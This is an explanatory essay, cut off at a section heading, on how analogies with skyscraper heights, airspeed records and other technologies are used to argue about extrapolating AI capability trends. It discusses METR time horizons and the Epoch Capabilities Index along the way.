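# Historical Technology Analogies in AI Risk Debates: Buildings, Nuclear Weapons and the Extrapolation of Trends

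## What is being compared, and what AI trends look like now

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies. Typically one side plots a measure of AI ability that has risen for years at a steady or accelerating rate, and extends the line to a level at which AI systems would do most skilled work or would be dangerous. The other side answers that the height of buildings and the speed of aircraft also rose through repeated records, and then stalled. Nuclear weapons are another comparison, used mostly by people who expect more change rather than less, because the explosive power of a single bomb jumped far above its earlier trend, the physical process was self-amplifying, and some eminent physicists had dismissed the prospect.

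Sceptics reply with the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", meaning S-shaped curves that flatten out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the slogan true but nearly useless, because it doesn't say when the flattening will happen. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the sceptical case using a baby rather than a building as the analogy. An infant who doubles in weight in its first four months will not keep doubling until it leaves for college, and he thinks people who extend AI graphs indefinitely make the same mistake. By contrast, the blogger Zvi wrote in November 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) less than a year away, though he allowed that the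 estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could intervene.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that these disputes are primarily about the history of technology and only secondarily about AI. That is probably too strong now that both sides argue over measured trends with error bars. But it does explain why the same few historical cases keep coming up, and why people who accept the same graph draw opposite conclusions from it.

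### How an argument by analogy works

Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are also similar in some further way. The known system is called the source, and the one the conclusion is about is called the target. Such arguments are generally inductive, so their premises support the conclusion to varying degrees but do not guarantee it.

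*Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) explains the terms with a stock example that compares an electric circuit with a plumbing system. In both, a difference between the two ends (of pressure in the pipe, of voltage in the wire) drives a flow through a channel. Narrowing a pipe reduces the flow of water, so one can correctly infer that a thinner wire will carry less current. Water also runs out of a pipe that is cut open, but it would be wrong to infer that a cut wire spills electricity. The two systems are equally similar in both cases, but only the first conclusion carries over, because the effect of narrowing depends on something pipes and wires share, a flow driven against resistance. The spill depends on water's ability to leave its pipe and run through open air, which household current, for practical purposes, cannot do.

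The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose *Models and Analogies in Science* shaped the modern discussion of analogy, distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between the source and the target, from vertical relations, which are causal relations between the features within each system. An argument by analogy needs both, and adding more similarities does not make up for a missing causal relation. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, so whether the causal link is good enough depends on the facts of the particular case.

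In the skyscraper analogy, tall buildings and AI systems share a record that rose quickly over a long period, with money and prestige at stake. The inferred feature is that the rise stops. The strength of that inference depends on why buildings stopped getting taller and whether that reason has a counterpart in AI. If extra floors stopped earning back their cost, for instance, the question is whether extra AI ability will also stop earning back its cost, which evidence about AI can answer. If the reason was peculiar to steel, lifts and wind, the comparison is like the spilled water example.

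### Three jobs for a historical case

The same historical case can do quite different work in an argument, and it needs different evidence for each job.

A single historical analogy can prove that something is possible. The airspeed record shows that a technology can improve quickly through several generations of engine and then stop, which disproves the claim that fast technological progress never stops. The atomic bomb shows that sudden jumps are possible too. Such proofs are easy to supply and hard to dispute, but they only refute claims that something never happens or must happen, and few careful people make those claims.

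A case can also help estimate how often trends like this one stop, and how soon. One case is nearly worthless for this purpose. The estimate needs many cases, chosen by a rule that someone set without looking at how each turned out. A list compiled by someone looking for technologies that stalled cannot show how common stalling is. Astral Codex Ten's "hall of fame" of failed forecasts of levelling-off (for birth rates, solar power and AI itself) has the same defect, because it includes only spectacular failures. It shows that experts can predict a plateau too early, but not how often they do.

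Finally, a case can supply a mechanism that explains why growth stopped or ran away. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and no country had enough reason to pay for the next type. A single well-understood case can be enough here, because the argument depends on the cause. But the arguer must then show that the same cause, or one that acts in the same way, is present in AI. This is Hesse's vertical link again, and the popular versions of the skyscraper argument mostly leave it out.

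Much of the confusion in these debates comes from mixing up the different things an analogy can be used to show. "Skyscrapers stopped, so AI will probably stop" uses a case that shows something can happen to draw a conclusion about how often it happens. "The bomb surprised everyone, so AI will" makes the same mistake. Weak analogies can still be useful. In the current edition of the *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* entry, Bartha distinguishes using analogies to justify conclusions from using them heuristically, to suggest hypotheses worth testing. For example, a comparison with aircraft may suggest a limit to look for in AI, even if it proves nothing about AI.

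### Terms for growth and for forecasting

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that it will keep growing in the same pattern as before. The forecast therefore depends on which pattern the forecaster sees in the past data.

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is constant. If it starts at $N_0$ and has doubling time $T$, it reaches $N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ after time $t$. Its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor.

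Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty-four months, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic fit implies that the trend will break before then. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams, starting in 1904, used the doubling rate of coal extraction to formulate a law of acceleration, extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

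An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. A technology can follow an S-curve even if the larger field around it does not. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects each individual technology to level off and a steeper successor to take over, so that the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

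A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how those past cases turned out, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the causes at work in the present case. For AI, "most technological records stall within a few decades" is an outside-view claim, and "chip factories cannot expand fast enough" is an inside-view claim. AI fits many reference classes at once (software, industrial technologies, weapons, general inventions like electricity), so people who take the outside view can still choose different classes and reach different forecasts.

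### METR's time horizon

The AI data series that people extrapolate most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has called the series the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Engineers and investors constantly share screenshots of it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, with six independent runs at each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. (The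 fitted curve is a logistic one, running from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones. It has no bearing on whether AI progress over the years follows an S-curve.)

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time for which an AI can work alone. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

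METR (2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task suite METR introduced in January 2026. It gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to the chart in May 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times as long, or about eight doublings in three years.

The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. On the newer suite, METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but that estimate predates a March 2026 correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. More recent accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*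 (2026), give four months. These differences matter a great deal when the trend is extended, because going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes almost exactly seven more doublings.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in a year | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, since 2019 | about 3.3 times | about 4 years |
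| 4 months | Newsroom America | 8 times | about 2 years 4 months |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | about 17 times | about 1 year 8 months |

All three rows are based on the assumption that exponential growth continues, which is the point in dispute. METR fits an exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR had seen no slowing that would justify a logistic curve. *METR Time Horizons* extends the trend at tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

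The starting point of 16 hours is itself uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, too few harder ones remain to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. Marcus replies, fairly, that there is still plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success, and he considers 50% a low bar anyway. But the ceiling is also a problem for sceptics. If METR's graph went flat near 16 hours, they would have to consider whether the task suite was the cause before concluding anything about the models.

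On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a METR update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in which some abilities still improve exponentially while judgement lags. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

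*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

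Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the unit of measurement. He recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was near the low end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the early gains after it were easier than the overall multiple suggests, and the later gains were more impressive.

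### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other widely used series. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from several dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, so it can still rank models after they reach the top of any single test. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

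Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that training gained 6 points a year. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch's score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, represents an average gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The 90% interval around the Fable 5 score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate, so a single release can't show whether the trend is changing.

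Globaia's dashboard of Epoch's data gives a later frontier score of 174, but the difference from 167 should not be read as a seven-point gain. Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and scores from before and after may not match. GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 122 on Globaia's dashboard but scored 126 in Epoch's own table in September.

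The strongest evidence of a recent change of pace comes from inside one company. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation with access to unreleased models. According to the findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attached substantial caveats, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.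 Zvi points out that the public models alone are still consistent with an unchanged pace, apart from a single step up at Mythos, so whether the index is now rising steadily or accelerating depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test.

### What the two series measure

Steady growth of 14 points a year on the ECI and a doubling of METR's time horizon every few months can describe the same progress. When Epoch AI compares the two series, it first takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which puts both on a roughly linear scale. "AI is improving exponentially" is therefore always a claim about a particular measure. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase. If he is right, it is risky to compare the shape of an AI curve with that of a curve for building heights, because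 metres are equal units and nobody knows whether ECI points are.

Both series are also weighted towards tidy tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and suit a newcomer with no background in the project; METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the real research tasks AI can manage are much shorter than extensions of METR's chart imply. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extensions predicted. In a smaller check by Epoch's own staff, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. These findings bear more on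 whether the curves may overstate what AI can do in real work than on whether each year's models are better than the last.

Both series measure capability rather than risk. A time horizon describes how hard a task an AI agent can complete when asked, and an ECI score describes how well a model does across many tests. The danger from a model also depends on what it does without being asked, who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how much damage the tasks within its reach could do. Two models with identical scores can differ in all of these. So whether forecasters show that the curves will keep rising or that they will flatten, they still have to argue separately for how dangerous the resulting models would be.

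## Tall buildings: a record that rose in bursts and stalled

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the height of the tallest known structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Around 2650 BC the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres high, and within about a century four more record-breaking pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing stood more than 20% taller than the highest pyramid until the Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889.

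AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018) distinguishes buildings, which have floors that people live or work on, from structures in general, which include monuments and radio masts. The main surge in building heights took place in the United States, where Slate Star Codex's *No Skyscraper Stagnation* traces the record from 391 feet (119 metres) in about 1900 to 1,250 feet (381 metres) in 1931, when the Empire State Building opened. Builders had finished ten towers taller than 700 feet by 1933 and finished no more before 1960.

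The Empire State Building kept its record for about forty years. The World Trade Center passed it in the early 1970s, and the Sears Tower in Chicago reached 442 metres in 1974, according to *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height*, a review of the record-holders since 1890. The Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur added only 10 metres in 1998, and Taipei 101 reached 508 metres in 2004. In 2010 the Burj Khalifa in Dubai raised the record to 828 metres, a jump that AI Impacts equates to 90 years of progress at the earlier rate. An American television mast had reached 628.8 metres in 1963, while the Empire State Building still held the record, but the mast has no floors and cables hold it upright.

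The next record-holder, the Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, is under construction and far behind schedule. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal announced it in August 2011 and promised to build it in 36 months, according to Gulf News' *Jeddah Tower crosses 116 floors, aims for completion by end-2028* (2026). Work stopped in 2018 with 63 of 157 floors complete, and resumed in January 2025. At the end of October, Kim (2026) reported in *Future world’s tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* that the tower had reached 121 floors and 484 of its planned 1,000 or so metres, and was gaining four floors a month. The contractor expected it to pass 500 metres around Thanksgiving, but on 1 December TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026) still described that mark as ahead. The project's structural engineer expects the structure to reach full height at the end of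 2028. If it does, the Burj Khalifa will have held the record for about eighteen years.

### Extending the line from 1931

Suppose someone in 1931 had extended the American record the way people now extend AI graphs. The height had grown 3.2 times in 31 years, which gives an annual growth rate of

$$\left(\frac{1250}{391}\right)^{1/31} - 1 \approx 3.8\%$$

and a doubling every 18 to 19 years. Another 79 years at that rate leads to about 24,000 feet (7,400 metres) in 2010. The Burj Khalifa, finished that year, is 2,717 feet high, so the forecast would have been almost nine times too high.

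Most of that error comes from assuming exponential growth. The record had risen by about 28 feet a year on average, and a straight line through the same two points would have predicted about 3,400 feet for 2010, only a quarter too high. The data available in 1931 slightly favoured the straight line. In 1913 the record-holder was the Woolworth Building, at 241 metres; the straight line gives 229 metres for that year and the exponential gives 194. But the record had not yet doubled twice, and with so little growth the two curves are hard to tell apart. Slate Star Codex describes American growth after the spurt as extremely linear.

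The choice of years matters too, as these growth rates for the world's tallest building show.

| Period | Heights | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1931 | 119 to 381 m | 3.8% | 18 to 19 years |
| 1931–1974 | 381 to 442 m | 0.35% | about 200 years |
| 2004–2010 | 508 to 828 m | 8.5% | 8 to 9 years |
| 1900–2017 (Barr (2017)) | 119 to 828 m | 1.67% | about 42 years |
| Since 1890, smoothed (*The Economics of Record-Breaking Height*) | 12 record-holders | 1.24% | about 56 years |

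Even the method of averaging changes the result. The last row is a smoothed rate over all the record-holders, while using only the 94-metre World Building of 1890 and the Burj Khalifa of 2010 gives 1.8% a year.

Nobody in 1931 could have calculated the smoothed long-run rate of 1.24% a year, because much of the data behind it came later. It would have given a fairly good forecast, since growth at that rate from the Empire State Building leads to about 1,010 metres in 2010, a fifth too high. A forecaster in 1931 could instead have looked further back. Between the highest pyramid and the Empire State Building, the record for structures of all kinds grew 2.6 times in about 4,500 years, a rate that would have added less than 10 metres by 2010. So the short window gave a forecast almost nine times too high, and the very long one gave less than half the true height. To choose between windows, a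 forecaster needed some reason from outside the data, such as a view about what steel frames had changed and how much taller they could make buildings.

The record height stood still for forty years and then rose again, so a careless version of the sceptics' story, in which skyscrapers shot up and then stopped for good, is wrong. If the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 metres in 2028, the record will have grown by about 1% a year since 1931, much more slowly than during the spurt.

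### Why builders stopped going higher

In *Why skyscrapers are so short* (Works in Progress), Brian Potter distinguishes the engineering, economic and legal limits on building height. Before the late nineteenth century all three limits were low. A taller masonry building needs thicker walls at the bottom, so each new floor takes space from the floors below. The 16-storey Monadnock Building in Chicago has walls six feet thick at its base. Stairs were a bigger obstacle, because tenants paid less for floors they had to climb to, and ordinary buildings stayed at five or six storeys.

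Two inventions removed these obstacles. A metal skeleton could carry the load without thick walls, and the price of steel fell from $170 a ton in 1867 to $32 in 1884, making it cheap enough to use. The passenger lift became safe after Elisha Otis introduced a brake for snapped cables in 1853, and it made the upper floors, previously the least valuable in a building, some of the most valuable. The spurt of 1900 to 1931 came from builders exploiting these two one-time changes.

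The remaining physical limit came mostly from wind. The weight a building must carry rises in proportion to its height, but the bending force of the wind rises with the square of the height and the sway with its fourth power. Doubling a tower's height while changing nothing else would therefore make it sway 16 times as far. Potter cites engineers' estimates that a steel frame could reach perhaps 10,000 feet if it had only to bear its own weight, and about half that if it also had to resist sideways forces. The 3.8% trend would have crossed 5,000 feet in about 1968. Someone who knew the engineering could have rejected the forecast of 24,000 feet, but could not have foreseen the forty-year gap, because the Empire State Building was only about a quarter of the possible height.

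The economic limit was much lower. A taller building needs more lifts to carry people to the upper floors at the busiest hour, and the shafts take up space on every floor they pass through. Water needs more pressure, foundations must be stronger, and workers and materials take longer to reach the top during construction. The return on investment therefore rises with height only up to a point and then falls. According to Works in Progress, developers have traditionally considered 60 to 70 storeys the best height for an office tower on expensive land. The planners of the Empire State Building calculated that 75 was best.

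*The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* disputes the idea that developers built beyond this point out of vanity. It estimates that New York's record-holders between 1890 and 1931 offered an average expected return of 8%, and that none offered less than the 5% investors then considered reasonable. These estimates use rents that developers announced or that were typical at the time, so they reflect what investors could hope for rather than what the buildings earned. They are also compatible with Potter's account, because a tower can make money and still make less than a shorter one would have on the same land.

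Building tall did not get much cheaper either. Slate Star Codex divided the cost of each decade's tallest American skyscraper, in 2013 dollars, by its height and found that the cost per foot had changed little, if at all, since the Empire State Building. This is a rough calculation with one tower per decade, and it replaces One World Trade Center, whose protection against terrorism made it about three times as expensive per foot as any other. Still, the lack of a steady fall in cost helps to explain why the most profitable height moved so little.

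Zoning affected ordinary buildings more than it affected the height record. Chicago capped heights at 130 feet in 1893, but New York's 1916 code let a tower rise to any height over a quarter of its plot, provided the rest of the building stepped back. The Empire State Building went up under that code. For ordinary buildings, Works in Progress cites a 2005 study by the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues, who found that Manhattan rents were about twice the cost of adding another floor and attributed the difference to regulation.

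The Depression ended the spurt, and the Second World War prolonged the pause. Neither had anything to do with construction technology. Weak demand for offices remained a problem even after the record rose again. The World Trade Center contributed to a glut of office space in the mid-1970s, and New York State rented about a fifth of the complex to help fill the towers. Sears, which had built its tower partly for future growth, defaulted on the building in 1994.

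Later developers found other ways to profit from height. When one company owns the surrounding district, a famous tower raises the value of its other land. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* estimates that a view of the Burj Khalifa adds about 14% to the price of a home, and that its observation deck takes in $150 million to $200 million a year, against a construction cost of about $1.5 billion. Stronger concrete and a new three-winged structure made the tower possible, but the developer no longer needed tenants for every floor, and the top 29% is unoccupied. The Jeddah Tower will be about twice as tall as Taipei 101 with only 23% more floor area. Record heights have grown faster than the useful space in the buildings, which is a reason for caution with any record that people have an incentive to break for its own sake.

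### Forecasting the tallest tower from the number of towers

Auerbach and Wan (2018), in *Forecasting the Urban Skyline with Extreme Value Theory*, treat the tallest building in the world as the largest of many random draws, rather than fitting a curve to the record. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such maximums, and insurers and climate scientists use it to estimate the chance of rare disasters.

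Their forecast first needs the number of future towers. Using 3,251 skyscrapers taller than 150 metres and with more than 40 floors, they found that the number completed each year had risen by about 8% annually since 1950. If that continues, the total will reach about 41,000 by 2050. They then needed to know how heights vary among the tallest buildings. Above a high enough threshold $u$, the theory predicts that the chance of a building exceeding the threshold by no more than $y$ metres is approximately

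$$1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess and $\xi$ determines how common very large values are. With the threshold at 225 metres, Auerbach and Wan estimated $\xi$ at about 0.2, which means that buildings far taller than the rest are rare but not extremely so.

They also found that this distribution had hardly changed since 1950. The median height of towers above 225 metres rose by only 0.19 metres a year, too little to distinguish from no change, while the tallest building doubled in height. The record rose because developers completed more towers, which gave more chances for an exceptional one. When $\xi$ is 0.2 and $n$ is large, the height of the tallest of $n$ buildings grows roughly in proportion to $n^{0.2}$. Growth of 8% a year in the number of towers then raises the record by about 1.5% a year, close to the long-run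 rates in the table.

To forecast the height of the tallest building in 2050, Auerbach and Wan drew about 8,400 heights from the distribution, kept the largest and repeated the process a thousand times. They predicted 1,134 metres, with a 77% chance of more than 1,000 metres and a 9% chance of more than a mile. When they tested the method using data only up to 1984, it predicted 3,082 skyscrapers by the end of 2017, when there were 2,988, and a tallest building of 924 metres, about a tenth taller than the Burj Khalifa.

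This result is much better than the extrapolation from 1931. But Auerbach and Wan start their data in 1950 and set aside the gap between the Depression and the Second World War as an anomaly, so their test excludes the event that ruined the earlier forecast. They acknowledge that another global upheaval could interrupt the trend. On their evidence, the skyscraper record was rising more or less just because more tall buildings were being built. Graphs of AI progress also follow record-holders, so their approach suggests asking whether ordinary new models are improving along with the best ones. If they are, the record is not rising merely because developers release more models.

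### What buildings can show about AI

The comparison between AI and skyscrapers comes from informal debate, but named sceptics have published similar analogies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes his own analogy for AI as a more sophisticated version of the story that building ever longer ladders will not get anyone to the Moon. He adds that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* notes that AI Snake Oil, a project by critics of AI hype, draws comparisons with processors and aircraft speeds. In a comment thread on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader made a similar point by observing that the aircraft carrier Nimitz is not exponentially bigger than the Titanic. The reader thought the best reply was that AI may have far more room to grow than a technology limited by the strength of steel.

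That answer would not defeat a well-made version of the skyscraper argument. Buildings also had plenty of room to grow in 1931. The record had more than tripled in a generation, the engineering limit was about four times higher, and investors had reasonable grounds to expect a profit. Then the record stood still for forty years, because the economy collapsed and extra floors were not worth enough for growth to resume sooner. Nobody could have foreseen this from a graph of heights. The absence of a nearby physical limit is therefore not by itself a good reason to expect growth in AI to continue. AI developers also need each increase in ability to pay for itself, and their investors can also run out of money. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* lists limits that AI will supposedly meet soon, including computing power and data, but the skyscraper argument doesn't need any of them.

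The argument shows that physical headroom does not guarantee continued growth, but it is a much weaker reason to expect AI to stall. The skyscraper spurt covered only 1.7 doublings, and the whole record from 1890 to 2010 covers about three, while METR's time horizon doubled about eight times in three years. Even allowing for the difference in units, building heights are a poor example of a long exponential trend that broke, because they never followed one. The timing of the stall also depended heavily on a depression and a war. An investment crash could interrupt AI in the same way, but a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of one from economic evidence rather than from building heights.

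The stall in height also did not reflect a general slowdown in technology. Slate Star Codex points out that the worst decades for American skyscrapers, from about 1940 to 1970, are the ones most people regard as the high point of technological progress, and concludes that skyscrapers are not a very good indicator of anything.

The more specific reply to the sceptics is that the main economic cause of the stall in building heights, limited demand, may have no counterpart in AI. Beyond some height, another floor adds little that people could not get more cheaply in a second building nearby. Cognitive work has no such obvious limit. A model that can do harder research or run a larger project can do work that weaker models cannot do at all, so buyers might keep paying for each improvement.

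But people who make this reply have to show more than a large demand for cognitive work in general. Demand for floor space also continued after 1950, and developers met it by completing about 8% more tall towers each year, while the typical very tall tower stayed almost the same height. They also made more of each floor usable. Works in Progress credits fluorescent lighting, which let people work further from the windows, with raising the usable share of a floor from 65% to as much as 80%. Companies might likewise meet their demand for cognitive work with many copies of cheap, adequate models rather than pay for the most capable ones. Spending on AI could then keep growing while the best models improved slowly. Evidence against this would be buyers paying enough for each new frontier model to cover its development cost, even when last year's models can already do most of their work.

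## Ships, aircraft and population: growth curves that broke

Aircraft speeds stalled for a reason similar to the one that held back tall buildings. Engineers could have gone further, but too few customers wanted to pay for it. The speed record also passed between several quite different types of vehicle, and it kept rising only as long as a new type arrived when the old one reached its limit.

### Stine's curve to infinite speed

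In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in the magazine *Analog*. In an excerpt, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plotted the top speed of human transport against the date. A runner could reach 10 mph in 30,000 BC and a rider 30 mph by 2000 BC. A train reached 128 mph in 1905, aircraft reached twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, and Stine expected a crewed vehicle to reach orbital speed in 1961. He noticed that each type of vehicle levelled off at a practical limit and a faster type then took over. As a result, the combined curve kept getting steeper even on a logarithmic scale, which means speed was growing faster than exponentially.

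Stine extended the curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would achieve "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this was too conservative. Retellings often say that his curve passed the speed of light in 1982, a milder claim than his. The date depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve he chose. The speed record rose from 10 mph with Stephenson's locomotive in 1830 to about 17,500 mph with the first crewed orbit in 1961, doubling roughly every 12 years. Steady exponential growth at that rate would reach the speed of light in about 2146.

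Stine had some reason to trust the steeper curve. According to him, the US Air Force's research office drew it in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, and Sputnik did so that October. More cautious forecasts were too late. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. Science fiction writers who extended a plain exponential also expected the Moon landing around the turn of the century. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969, so the most extreme curve gave the best forecasts for about fifteen years. It failed after that. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph on their way home in May 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

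In *The Spike* (1997), the science fiction writer Damien Broderick objects that Stine had drawn a single line through four or five unrelated histories. Nothing about horses, steam engines and rockets makes the next invention arrive on schedule. Stine admitted that a trend curve does not show how the predicted speed will be reached, but he inferred from the curve that a major breakthrough must be due within twenty years. This gets the causation backwards, since breakthroughs had made the curve rise. Stine answered the problem of energy in a similar way. A 100-ton ship at 99.99% of the speed of light would carry as much energy as well over a hundred million megatons of TNT, but according to another of his curves, each person would command the sun's entire output by 1981.

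Kurzweil's series of successor technologies has the same structure as Stine's curve. That structure describes transport between 1830 and 1969 quite well, but it gives no reason to expect the next successor by any particular date, or at all.

### Propellers, jets and rockets

The separate curves levelled off for reasons that engineers understand. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft because they are also rotating. As they approach the speed of sound, their drag rises sharply and they lose thrust. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 469 mph in 1939, and in 2017 the fastest piston-engined racer reached only about 530 mph.

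Jet engines have no propeller, but they must slow down the air they take in, and this heats it. Air at temperature $T$ (in kelvin), brought to rest relative to an aircraft flying at $M$ times the speed of sound, reaches a temperature of about

$$T_0 = T\,(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

Air at high altitude is about 217 K, or −56°C. The formula gives about 390°C at Mach 3.2 and more than 1,000°C at Mach 5. The hotter the incoming air, the less fuel the engine can burn before its turbine overheats, and the aircraft's skin also heats up. A rocket avoids the engine problem by carrying its own oxygen, but the oxygen is so heavy that a rocket plane can run its engine for only a few minutes.

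According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the official record rose by an average of 16 mph a year from 1903 until the mid-1950s, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965. The change began with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet whose 1956 record was 19 years ahead of the earlier trend. Extending the faster trend in a straight line from the 1965 record of about 2,070 mph gives nearly 10,000 mph by 2026. But the SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set a record of 2,193 mph (3,530 km/h) in July 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still gives that as the record for crewed air-breathing jets. The straight-line forecast is therefore more than four times too high, although the same method would have worked fairly well for the Empire State Building's successors.

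But the American test pilot William Knight had already flown faster in October 1967, nine years before the SR-71's record, when he reached 4,520 mph in the X-15 rocket plane. AI Impacts' series excludes the X-15 because it covers only aircraft that can take off under their own power, and a bomber had to carry the X-15 into the air. The height and date of the plateau therefore depend on which aircraft are counted.

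| What counts | Fastest crewed speed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Jets that take off under their own power | 2,193 mph | 1976 |
| Rocket planes that stay below orbit | 4,520 mph | 1967 |
| Any vehicle | about 24,800 mph | 1969 |

An engineer who predicted in 1960 that jet speeds would level off at around Mach 3 would have been right, but by the end of the decade rockets were carrying people much faster than that. Similarly, a good argument that large language models will level off does not by itself show that AI progress will.

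### Why nobody paid for the next aircraft

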